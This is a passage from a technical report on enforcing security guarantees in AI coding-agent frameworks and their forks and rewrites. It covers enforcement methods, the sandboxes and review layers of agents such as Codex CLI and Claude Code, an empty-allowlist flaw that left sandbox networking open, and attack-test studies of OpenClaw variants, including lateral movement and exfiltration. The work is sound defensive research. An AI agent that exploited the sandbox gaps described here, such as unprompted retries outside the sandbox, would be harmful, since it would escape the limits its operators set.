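Developers can state or enforce each condition from the inventory in at least seven ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how hard each makes it to break the condition by accident. The costs are rough guesses.

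| Method | Cost | After a fork | After a port | After a rewrite | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose in a document | An hour or so | Still there, perhaps out of date | Useful if the translator reads it | Useful if the team reads it | Someone changes the code but not the text |
| Comment beside the code | Minutes | Still there | Lost unless the translator copies it | Lost unless someone reads the old code | A developer overlooks it |
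| Check while the program runs | Hours | Still there until someone removes it | May behave differently with a new library | Someone has to write it again | One call site lacks it |
| Type that only checked values can have | Days, because many functions change | Still there, and the compiler rejects violations | Depends on the new language | Only the idea survives | Code gets around the type, or the check behind it is wrong |
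| Single enforcement point | Little in new code, weeks in old code | Still there until a new feature bypasses it | One function to translate | Easy to copy as a design | One flaw affects every operation |
| Operating-system enforcement | Thousands of lines for several platforms | Works if the host has the same setup | Survives a new language but not a new platform | The team can reuse the policy | The framework doesn't turn it on, or passes it the wrong settings |
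| Formal proof | Potentially years of expert work | Holds only for unchanged code | The specification survives, but the proof doesn't | The same | An assumption is false |

Developers still need the weaker methods alongside the stronger ones. A compiler error stops a developer from breaking a rule, but only a comment or document explains why the rule exists.

Codex CLI's command rules include their own tests. Barbaste and colleagues show a rule that allows `git status` and lists examples of commands it should and shouldn't match. Codex tests these examples when it loads the file. If a port compared commands slightly differently, its developers would find out when they loaded the old rules, but only if an example covered the difference. Barbaste and colleagues recommend keeping safety rules in separate files because these survive changes to the rest of the program, but they didn't measure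 this, and the code that reads the files can still change.

Types can let the compiler catch a missing check. Suppose only a framework's path-checking function can create a `WorkspacePath`, and every function that writes to disk requires its path to have that type. If a developer adds a download tool that passes the model's text directly to one of those functions as the path, the code won't compile. Codex similarly uses a type to guarantee that a path is a full path, which is a weaker condition.

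The type records only that the framework checked the path earlier, so another program could still replace a folder with a link before the write. A port may also stop enforcing the type. Python ignores type annotations while a program runs, so a rule that the compiler enforced in Rust has almost no effect in Python unless the developers run a separate type checker on every change.

### The arithmetic of a single enforcement point

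A single enforcement point is one piece of code that every operation of a given kind must pass through, and where the framework applies the rule. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object, not just the first access (Zhang, Su and colleagues, *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, 2025). Operating systems do this in the kernel. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent framework to a kernel, and the framework's tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel.

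A small calculation shows why this matters for a rewrite. Suppose 12 call sites write to disk, and each has to meet 3 conditions: follow links first, compare whole folder names and refuse if the check fails. That makes 36 obligations. If all writes go through one function, there are only 3. Now suppose that each obligation survives the rewrite with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others:

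- All 36 survive with probability 0.99³⁶, or about 0.70.
- All 3 survive with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97.

These figures are invented, and assuming that the copies fail independently is unrealistic, because a developer who misunderstands a condition will probably get it wrong at all 12 call sites. If the 12 copies of each condition always survived or failed together, the scattered design would also have a probability of 0.97. The real difference is probably between zero and the 27 points above.

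The calculation also overstates the benefit of the single function, because it assumes that all 12 call sites use it. If developers could forget to use it at any of them, there are 12 more obligations, and the probability of meeting all 15 is about 0.86. Developers can replace those 12 with one by adding a build check that rejects any other code that writes to disk. That leaves 4 obligations and raises the probability to about 0.96. In this example, the function adds about 16 percentage points and the build check adds another 10.

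The drawback of a single enforcement point is that a mistake in the shared function exposes all 12 operations, rather than the one exposed by a mistake at a single call site. The usual remedy is defense in depth, which means putting another layer behind the first. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a design guide for agent software, recommends three layers, in which the framework refuses arguments outside its permissions, a second component reviews the call, and an operating-system sandbox stops whatever the first two let through.

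If two layers each failed 3% of the time, independently of each other, both would fail in only about 1 case in 1,100, but layers often share inputs. For example, Claude Code merges the paths and domains from its permission rules into its sandbox settings, according to Anthropic. An operator who writes one rule too broadly can therefore weaken both layers at once. The inventory should list the settings each layer reads so that reviewers can see which ones are shared.

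### How eleven agents divide enforcement

Policy code decides whether an action may start, usually from its name and arguments. The operating system limits what a program can do after it has started. The eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues rely on these to very different degrees:

| Main limit on commands | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and Claude Code if the user turns them on |
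| A container or other separate environment | OpenHands, and Hermes and mini-swe-agent in some configurations |
| Policy code or the user's approval | OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Aider, and OpenClaw by default |
| None built in, apart from a trust check on project settings | Pi |

An earlier edition of the study by Barbaste and colleagues covered eight agents. The two largest were the only two with sandboxes for several operating systems, so the researchers concluded that size and sandboxing were correlated. They withdrew this conclusion after adding Hermes and OpenCode, which are large but have no operating-system restrictions of their own. They now describe such a sandbox as a choice, and one that takes a lot of work and several thousand lines of code.

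Codex uses both kinds of enforcement. It checks a command first against the written rules and then with any hooks. If the command would still need the user's approval, a separate model session called Guardian can review it. Codex treats a late or malformed answer from Guardian as a refusal. These three layers check the request, and the operating system then restricts the program regardless of the result.

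Hermes relies more on policy code. It blocks commands that match twelve destructive patterns even when the user has turned off approvals. It reads the approval setting only once, at startup, so hostile text that arrives later can't change it. Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands when commands run in a container, unless the container can access a folder on the host. This exception isn't in the container code, so anyone who ports only that code would lose the protection.

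OpenHands combines the verdicts of several analyzers by taking the most cautious one. If an analyzer fails, OpenHands counts the failure as a high-risk verdict. However, a separate setting determines whether high-risk actions need the user's confirmation, and it can be set to never ask.

Even where the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, policy code usually determines which commands they apply to. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. According to Anthropic, a permission rule that allows the command also approves this retry by default, so the user sees no prompt. A user who wrote the rule to avoid repeated prompts may not realize that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. An operator can turn these retries off. A derivative with the same sandbox needs to keep that setting, and its developers should probably turn retries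 off by default.

Barbaste and colleagues read the agents' source code but did not attack the agents, so their study gives evidence of where developers put the limits but does not test how well they hold. For Claude Code, they used a copy of the source from March 2026.

### Failing closed and the empty list

Anthropic's open-source library sandbox-runtime restricts the files and websites that a program can reach, and Claude Code's sandbox uses it. Operators list the permitted sites in the `allowedDomains` setting. Versions before 0.0.16 allowed all network access when this list was empty, although an empty list should block all access according to the documentation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) dates the advisory about this flaw to December 4, 2025.

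Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* traces the flaw to one line of reasoning in the code. To permit some sites and block others, the library sends traffic through a proxy. With no permitted sites, there is nothing for a proxy to let through, so the library correctly worked out that it didn't need one. But it used the same answer to decide whether to restrict the network at all:

| Network setting | Needs a proxy? | Restricted before the repair? | Restricted after it? |
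|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No | No | No |
| Empty list | No | No | Yes |
| One permitted site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's developers separated the two questions. The library now restricts the network whenever the operator has supplied any network setting. On Linux the program starts in its own empty network, and its only way out is through a proxy, if there is one. This design fails closed. If the proxy is missing, the program has no connection, whereas in the old design it had an unrestricted one. The mistake affected both Linux and macOS because the code for both used the same answer.

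A flaw like this is easy to miss because nothing stops working. A user who had listed one site would have seen the others blocked, and a user with an empty list would have seen every program run normally. *allowedDomains*, a post by a user who had relied on the empty list, reports that Claude Code could reach any server on the internet. According to the post, Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.0.55, described the change in the changelog as "Fix proxy DNS resolution", and gave a CVE number only to the library.

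*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10. That may be reasonable for the average user, since hostile code must already be running in the sandbox, but anyone who chose the empty list had asked for complete isolation and got none. Fork maintainers who work through advisories in order of severity would reach this one last.

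An empty list can mean at least three things:

| Meaning | What a program can reach | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Permit no sites | Nothing | The documentation of sandbox-runtime |
| Apply no list | Everything that no other rule forbids | Blaxel, a service that runs code in sandboxes |
| Nobody has chosen yet | Whatever the default allows | Programs that treat an empty list like a missing one |

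Blaxel's setting is also called `allowedDomains`, according to its *Proxy domains* documentation. A developer who copied the settings unchanged when moving a framework from sandbox-runtime to Blaxel would turn complete isolation into open access, even if neither product had a flaw.

Some products distinguish a missing setting from an empty one. According to E2B's *Internet access*, its sandbox service permits a default DNS server if the list of DNS servers is left out, but none if the list is empty. This works as long as every program that handles the settings preserves the difference. It is safer to name the options, as Vercel does with its "deny-all" policy. Happy, a tool that uses sandbox-runtime, has three named network modes (allowed, blocked and custom), according to its manual, *Sandbox Configuration*. Docker asks users of its sandboxes to choose a starting policy if they haven't already.

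A developer can build the same distinction into a type. In TypeScript it might look like this:

```
type NetworkPolicy =
  | { mode: "deny-all" }
  | { mode: "allow-only"; sites: [string, ...string[]] }
  | { mode: "allow-all" }
```

The second line of options requires at least one site, so an empty list no longer matches any option and the developer has to choose a mode by name. But settings usually come from a file, which the compiler doesn't check. The framework therefore has to check the file when loading it, and must not start if the policy matches none of the three modes.

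The type makes the operator's intent unambiguous, but the code could still enforce "deny-all" incorrectly. A test can check for this by starting a harmless server on the test machine's network and trying to reach it from the sandbox with a missing policy, an empty list, a list that omits the server and a list that includes it. Each case needs an expected result on every operating system. Before the repair, the empty-list case would have failed on every run.

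**Ambiguous settings also need a rule.** Some ways of writing an IPv6 address can also mean a shorter address followed by a port number. Anthropic says Claude Code blocks every possible reading of such an entry on its list of forbidden hosts. On the list of permitted hosts, it never allows more than the user wrote. Both rules fail closed, but an entry on the forbidden list that has no valid reading blocks nothing, so a typo there removes a protection. Refusing to start and naming the entry in an error message would be safer.

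Failing closed can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Chromium on Linux refuses to start if it finds no usable sandbox, but its error message includes the option that disables the sandbox, and many people who run it in containers add that option. If Cursor's sandbox isn't available, Cursor instead falls back to a list of permitted commands and asks the user about any others. Several users in the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session* reported that this happened in the command-line version while the sandbox worked in the editor on the same computer. Asking is a reasonable fallback when a user is present, but an unattended agent should stop because nobody is there to answer.

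### A self-check at start-up

A framework can find many of these failures itself. Before it accepts any work, it attempts a few harmless actions that its sandbox should forbid, and it refuses to run if one succeeds. Each of these needs a control, a similar action that should succeed:

| Guarantee | Forbidden attempt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Commands write only inside the workspace | Create an empty file in a scratch folder outside it | Create one inside it |
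| Commands reach only permitted sites | Open a page on a site that isn't on the list | Open a page on one that is |
| Commands can't read stored passwords | Read a dummy file in a protected folder | Read a file in the workspace |
| Commands can't change the framework's settings | Create an empty file in the settings folder | Read the settings folder, if the policy allows it |

Without the controls, a sandbox would pass even if nothing in it worked, and a check would pass even if it never ran because the program for making connections wasn't installed.

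A firewall script for containers that run Claude Code, which CodeFactor displays in a copy from September 2025, tests its own rules. It blocks outgoing traffic except to listed addresses, then tries to open example.com, which isn't listed. If the connection succeeds, the script exits with an error. It then tries GitHub, which is listed, and exits with an error if that connection fails. The firewall refuses blocked connections immediately instead of leaving them to time out, so the check is quick.

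The script also shows that a single connection attempt tests little of the policy. Its rules allow remote logins over SSH to any address on the internet and all traffic to neighboring machines on the host's network. Both may be deliberate, but an operator who saw "Firewall verification passed" could easily think the agent could reach only the listed sites. A self-check should attempt one connection of each type the policy is supposed to block.

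The script also looks up the addresses of eight services and exits with an error if any lookup fails, even for the error-reporting and analytics services. An outage at one of those could keep developers from working, and they might respond by removing the whole script. A warning would be enough for a failed lookup, because an address missing from the list of permitted sites only makes the sandbox stricter.

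**The attempts have to go through the same code as the agent's commands.** For a manual check of Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic tells users to have the model run the test commands. A command that the user types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't test the sandbox. An automatic check has the same problem if it starts programs through a different function than the agent's tools do.

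Checking that the sandbox program is present isn't enough either. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* requires sandbox-runtime 0.0.20 or later, which excludes versions with CVE-2025-66479, and says that GitLab's runner checks at run time whether sandbox-runtime is available and working. A check that only looked for the program, or confirmed that it reported a version number, would have passed on a computer with a flawed version, where the sandbox started normally but left the network open.

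Trying to reach the internet at start-up would very likely have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's security exercises on the first day instead of six months later. But a self-check covers only the moment it runs. Claude Code, for example, applies changes to its lists of folders during a session, so the relevant attempts should run again after a change. An attacker who already controls the framework can also fake the result, so if that is a concern, a separate program that starts the framework should make the attempts and read the results.

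### One test suite for several implementations

A conformance suite is a set of tests for a specification rather than for one program, so the original framework and its forks, ports and rewrites can all use it. Developers run it before a release, so it can take hours, while a self-check has to finish in seconds.

The suite needs a data file of test cases, plus a small adapter for each implementation. Each case lists the guarantee, the files and settings to prepare, the action to attempt and the required result. The adapter translates the action into a tool call and reports what happened. Many of the cases come from tests based on past advisories. Each expected result follows from the wording of the guarantee.

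Each test should have four possible results: passed, failed, not supported and not run. If a framework has no Windows sandbox, "not supported" is accurate, but it must not count as a pass. Grida's guide says that anyone using the early Windows version of sandbox-runtime needs their own regression suite before claiming Windows support.

Agent projects already do some of this. One tool for running code in containers has a test, shown on Glama, that allows a single site, tries to open another from inside the container and checks for a specific error. Checking for a specific error is good practice because a typo in the test program would also cause an error, which could otherwise be mistaken for a successful block.

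A broader example is Omnigent, a program from Databricks that runs other companies' agents behind a common interface. Its developers test the agents with a shared set of probes, including one that checks whether an agent obeys when a policy denies an action. Barbaste and colleagues report that Omnigent has adapters for 23 agents, but that live checks cover only the four main ones connected through software development kits. For the rest, the list of capabilities is a best-effort declaration. Barbaste and colleagues don't report any faults found by the probes.

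Cryptography, where many libraries also implement the same few standards, provides better evidence. In 2016 Google released Wycheproof, a collection of more than 80 tests based on known attacks, which had already uncovered more than 40 security flaws in widely used libraries. Those libraries had their own tests, so the shared suite found mistakes that each project had missed. Sandboxes are harder to test this way because the result depends on the host and its settings as well as on the code. The suite should therefore run on every platform the framework supports, in the configuration that users get.

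### What a formal proof covers

Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a formal proof covers every input, but only for a mathematical description of the program and under stated assumptions. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, makes mistakes in the argument very unlikely, but the description or an assumption may still not match reality.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what its specification describes. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took around 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later proofs showed that a properly configured seL4 keeps programs from changing or reading each other's data, but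 they don't cover leaks through timing. None of these proofs cover the Linux, macOS or Windows kernels, on which agents normally run.

A proof about one small component needs less work. Native Client, an older Google sandbox, let a browser run compiled programs after a checker had confirmed that they couldn't leave their own area of memory. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues proved in *RockSalt* (2012) that a new version of the checker accepts only programs that obey this rule. The proof depends on their own model of how the processor behaves.

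Amazon's Cedar is closer to what an agent framework needs. It is a language for rules about who may do what, and its developers proved properties of a simplified model of it, such as that a request is denied unless some rule permits it. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, which the developers check by differential testing, giving it and the model the same random requests and comparing the results. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) reports that the developers found 4 bugs through the proofs and 21 more through differential testing and other randomized tests. The proofs apply to the model, and only testing supports the claim that the Rust program behaves the same way. A model is also useful for a framework that people will port, because developers can test a version in any language against it.

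The function that decides whether a path is inside the workspace would be a sensible first candidate for a proof. It is small, many tools depend on it, and the property is easy to state: any path the function accepts leads to a place inside the workspace. But the proof would normally assume that no folder changes between the check and the write. Most of OpenClaw's repeated file flaws violated that assumption, so the theorem could have been true of every affected version. The assumption belongs in the inventory as a separate condition, along with what makes it true.

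Language models can now write machine-checked proofs, so verification may take far less effort than it did for seL4. Someone still has to choose which property to prove and check the proof's assumptions against the real system. A fork's developers have to rerun the proof whenever they change the code it covers, and a port needs either a new proof or a comparison with the formal model.

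## Judging whether a fork or rewrite can be relied on

Most people who use a fork or rewrite did not help write it, so they have to decide whether to rely on it from the code, a trial installation and whatever others have published. Attack tests and public records of flaws are the easiest evidence to find, but both are easy to misread.

### What attack tests can show

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products built on it: AutoClaw from Zhipu AI, QClaw from Tencent, KimiClaw from Moonshot AI, MaxClaw from MiniMax and ArkClaw from Volcano Engine. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories, which follow an attack from gathering information to causing damage. Attacks had an overall success rate of 19% against OpenClaw. MaxClaw did slightly better, at 16%, and the other four derivatives did worse, with rates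 of up to 55% for QClaw.

The products ran on different models, so these figures don't isolate the framework's effect. OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini, for example, and QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. But the researchers also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model behind KimiClaw. With that model, "lateral movement" attacks, which try to get from the agent's computer to others on the network, succeeded 8.33% of the time against OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time against KimiClaw.

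The category has only 12 cases, so the percentages stand for 1 case and 8 cases and are less precise than their decimals suggest. The table gives some of the Kimi K2.5 results as counts, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from them. Each interval is roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the result.

| Category | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 1 of 12 (0% to 38%) | 8 of 12 (35% to 90%) |
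| Sending data out | 3 of 15 (4% to 48%) | 0 of 15 (0% to 22%) |
| All 13 categories | 50 of 205 (19% to 31%) | 84 of 205 (34% to 48%) |

The gap in lateral movement is probably not just luck. If both products were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 1 of 106 comparisons. This evidence is weaker if a reader picks the category for its striking gap, because the chance that at least one of the 13 categories shows such a gap is as high as 12%. The overall success rate is better evidence, since KimiClaw's is 17 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

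Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent when many cases in a category resemble one another. The study also collected just over 1,200 rounds, about one attempt per case for each product, although a model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time.

### Why the gap doesn't prove a broken sandbox

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the framework because the model was the same. They suggest that KimiClaw coordinates its tools more deeply, keeps going longer on multi-step tasks and is more permissive during execution. This explanation may be right, but none of these traits is a sandbox guarantee.

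OpenClaw normally runs on the user's own machine, while Moonshot sells KimiClaw mainly as a hosted service, with a web terminal and its own file-upload tool. An attack that depends on a certain program or a neighboring machine can succeed only where that program or machine exists. The researchers' typical example of lateral movement in KimiClaw is an attempt to log in to other machines, so they may have counted an attempt as a success even if no login worked.

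Whether such an attempt breaks a guarantee depends on the settings. OpenClaw's container has no network access by default, but the sandbox is also off by default, and without it there is no guarantee that commands can't reach other machines. Similarly, two of the test cases got outside OpenClaw's workspace, one through a symbolic link. That would be a serious failure with the sandbox on, but OpenClaw's documentation warns that it can happen with the sandbox off.

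An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 requests for passwords and keys, so those requests don't show what would have happened if it had complied. KimiClaw's website rejects messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which might explain some of its better results.

KimiClaw could still have lost a sandbox guarantee. Its add-on opens its own terminal sessions, and if these bypass a sandbox that the operator has turned on in OpenClaw, KimiClaw has broken the rule that all commands go through the sandbox. The success rates don't show whether this happens, but a reviewer could check it in an afternoon.

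In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They ran 406 tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, with five models each. Every task ran in a containerized copy of the real product. They planted fake passwords with unique markers and checked nine output channels, such as messages and log files, for leaks.

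With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was close to 22% on all three products, so SeClaw's extra protection made almost no difference. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of SeClaw. Part of SeClaw's improvement came from leaving out features, including the loader for plugins that come with skills. This is a legitimate way to make a product safer, but anyone who needs those plugins can't use SeClaw.

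Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on the products without this hardening, whichever model was running. The model has no chance to refuse because a plugin runs inside the framework's own process, which makes tests like this the most useful for judging a sandbox.

A reviewer can get the same kind of evidence without the model by using differential testing, which means sending the same fixed tool calls to the original and the derivative and comparing the results. The harmless attempts from a start-up self-check are a good first set.

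### What a clean record means

A fork or rewrite with no security advisories may have sound code, but it is also possible that nobody has looked for flaws or that its developers fix them without telling anyone.

A lack of reported vulnerabilities is weak evidence that a young project is secure. Alfadel and colleagues, cited by Shifat and colleagues, studied 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages and found that flaws often took more than three years to be discovered. Discovery has since become much faster. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports nearly five times as many CVE discoveries across more than 14,000 open-source projects in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. But someone still has to run the tools on a project, and most forks attract little attention.

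A fork's lack of reported vulnerabilities can even be a bad sign if the original project is heavily studied. Niu and colleagues count more than 130 CVEs for OpenClaw in 2026. A fork made that January inherited many of those flaws, so its developers should have had some to announce. If they have published nothing, they may have merged the fixes without announcing them, or missed them.

Good signs that a project gets security scrutiny are a working address for reporting flaws, published reports that credit outside researchers, and commit messages that name advisories. Another sign is how the developers respond to reports. In the GitSpawn case, one team didn't answer six messages, and its fix later appeared in the code without a listed version.

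### What advisories contain and leave out

Shifat and colleagues studied 295 GitHub advisories covering 133 packages. A typical advisory lists the affected package and versions, the flaw, the type of coding mistake, the severity and whether a fix exists. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data, including 10 of the 22 in Go packages, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a published flaw has been fixed.

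The records have no field for whether the software uses a language model or whether the model's output can trigger the flaw. The researchers had to read each package's documentation to find out, and classified 84 of the 133 as built around language models. In 20 of the 100 advisories they then examined more closely, the software gave a model too much power to act, and in 18 an attacker could manipulate the model through its input. The standard classification might call such a flaw "command injection" without showing that the command came from the model, so a reviewer has to work that out from the description or the code.

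The study covers only published flaws that were in GitHub's database and matched the study's search terms, so it can't show how many flaws developers fixed without publishing them.

A record can also apply to a fork without naming it, as the advisory that named only QEMU applied to PANDA. Version numbers don't help much. If the original's advisory covers "versions before 2.4", a user of version 1.1 of the fork can't tell whether it has the flaw. A fork that kept the original's numbering could be more misleading, because its version 2.5 would look safe even if nobody had merged the fix. Searching the shared commit history, as Lefeuvre and colleagues did, finds some of these cases, but a reviewer of a single fork can look for the fix in its code.

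Unannounced security fixes cause more trouble for derivatives than for the original. The original's users get the fix with their next update, even if they don't know about it. A fork's developers have to choose which commits to merge, and a security fix with a dull title looks like routine maintenance. Attackers can still find it by comparing versions. Developers sometimes have a good reason to delay an announcement, since publishing the details at once would expose users who haven't updated, but this only justifies a delay. Once the update has had time to spread, staying silent mainly hurts people who maintain copies.

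### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make some of this a legal duty for companies that supply software or connected devices in the EU. Under the act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that sells a fork under a new name will normally count as a manufacturer.

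A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and must also fix the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it has to share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. All this applies to open-source components too. The law has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties don't apply yet:

| Duty of a manufacturer | Applies from |
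|---|---|
| Report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to the authorities, and inform affected users | September 11, 2026 |
| Take due care when choosing components | December 11, 2027 |
| Report a component's flaw to its maintainer, fix it and share any fix | December 11, 2027 |
| Publish information about repaired flaws | December 11, 2027 |
| Supply the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws | December 11, 2027 |

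In December 2026, only the first row applies. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The other duties will apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after the 2027 date.

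The rule on publishing repaired flaws will largely end silent repairs by manufacturers, although they may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to update. The duty to share fixes is weaker for forks than the legal text suggests. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 exempts a manufacturer from reporting a flaw if it no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* quotes wording that explicitly applies this to manufacturers who have forked the component. The legal text contains no such exception, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance changes no obligation. A company with an independent fork will probably still follow the guidance, so the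 original's developers may never hear about the flaw.

Open-source developers who don't make money from their software have no duties as manufacturers, and neither do people who only contribute code to someone else's project. FOSDEM's *Helpful replies for FOSS developers* has a ready-made reply they can send to companies that demand a fix. Even if the code is published openly, charging more for support than it costs to provide, or using the software to sell other services, can make the supply commercial and end the exemption.

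The law also has a lighter set of rules for "stewards", organizations such as foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited flaws. The article with these duties isn't among those that apply early, so on a plain reading the duties begin in December 2027. Stewards can't be fined under the act, while manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

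None of this helps a reviewer much yet. The main rules don't cover a volunteer's fork. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they also don't cover software that people only use remotely, unless it supports the functions of a product they have installed. The Linux Foundation found that only 41% of manufacturers expect to comply fully by December 2027. But a reviewer can already ask a commercial supplier for what the law will require, including a list of components, a contact for reporting flaws and the date when security support ends. A supplier that can't provide these a year before the deadline probably has no process for producing them.

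### A worked acceptance review

The projects, company and figures in this example are invented. An accounting firm with 40 employees wants to use Dunlin, a fork of an agent framework called Sandpiper, because it connects to the firm's bookkeeping software. Dunlin would run on employees' Macs, which also hold confidential client files. It is nine months old, has two maintainers and last merged Sandpiper's code four months ago.

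Sandpiper's developers have published 48 advisories since the fork. Dunlin's maintainers keep a log of them, which the reviewer compares with the code:

| Status of the advisory (invented figures) | According to the log | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Repair merged from Sandpiper | 27 | 25 |
| Repaired separately | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't apply, for a stated reason | 9 | 8 |
| Unexplained or not repaired | 8 | 11 |

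The reviewer checks ten of the 27 merged repairs at random and finds one missing, because a maintainer kept the old code when resolving a conflict. The reviewer then checks the other 17 and finds another missing. A random sample of ten would have missed both about 39% of the time, so checking every repair makes sense when the list is this short. One of the nine reasons is also out of date. According to the log, a flaw in the add-on installer doesn't apply because Dunlin has no installer, but the maintainers added one in the summer.

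Only some of the 11 remaining flaws matter to this firm. Six are in chat services it would turn off, and two can only crash the agent. The other three, one each in the patch tool, the installer and the container settings, could let the agent affect files outside its workspace.

Next, the reviewer lists the guarantees the firm needs, looks for tests in Dunlin's repository and tries each guarantee on one of the firm's Macs, using a spare user account with no client data:

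| Guarantee | Test in Dunlin's repository | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| File tools write only inside the workspace | Yes, but not for the patch tool | The patch tool created an empty file outside |
| Commands run in a container without network access | Yes, on Linux only | Held while Docker was running, but without Docker the commands ran directly on the Mac after a warning |
| The agent can't change its own settings | None | Held |
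| Only employees can give the agent instructions | None | Not tried, since the firm would turn off the chat services |

The reviewer rejects Dunlin for the employees' computers. One guarantee failed in the trial, and another depends on 40 people noticing whether Docker is running. The third held, but it has no test, so nobody would notice if the next release broke it. The maintainers have also fallen four months behind, and two of their merges lost a repair, so the firm can't expect them to fix these problems.

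The overall count played little part in this decision. Dunlin's maintainers have dealt with 37 of the 48 advisories (77%). The decision would have been the same if they had dealt with 47 and missed only the patch tool, because the firm needs that guarantee and the trial showed that it doesn't hold. If the missing repairs had all concerned chat services, the reviewer might have accepted Dunlin with those services removed.

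A reviewer who rejects a fork should list the changes that would reverse the decision. Here, the reviewer asks the maintainers to fix the three relevant flaws, with a test for each, and to stop Dunlin from running commands when the container isn't available. The reviewer also asks them to add a test that the agent can't change its settings, and to review new advisories within two weeks. The reviewer reports the patch-tool flaw to them privately because it affects other users too. In the meantime, two employees may try Dunlin in a virtual machine with made-up client data and no connection to the firm's network.

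The reviewer runs the same trials on Sandpiper, because rejecting the fork is only useful if the alternative is better. Sandpiper's patch tool passes, and an operator can set Sandpiper to stop when Docker isn't running. Sandpiper lacks the bookkeeping connection, but the firm could probably add that as a separate tool server, which would be much less code to maintain than a fork.

If Dunlin had been a rewrite, the reviewer would have had no merges to check. They would instead have written requirements based on Sandpiper's advisories, including those from before the rewrite began, and checked whether Dunlin met them. Dunlin's own code could also contain flaws that no Sandpiper advisory describes, so the reviewer would have relied more on the trials and less on the log.
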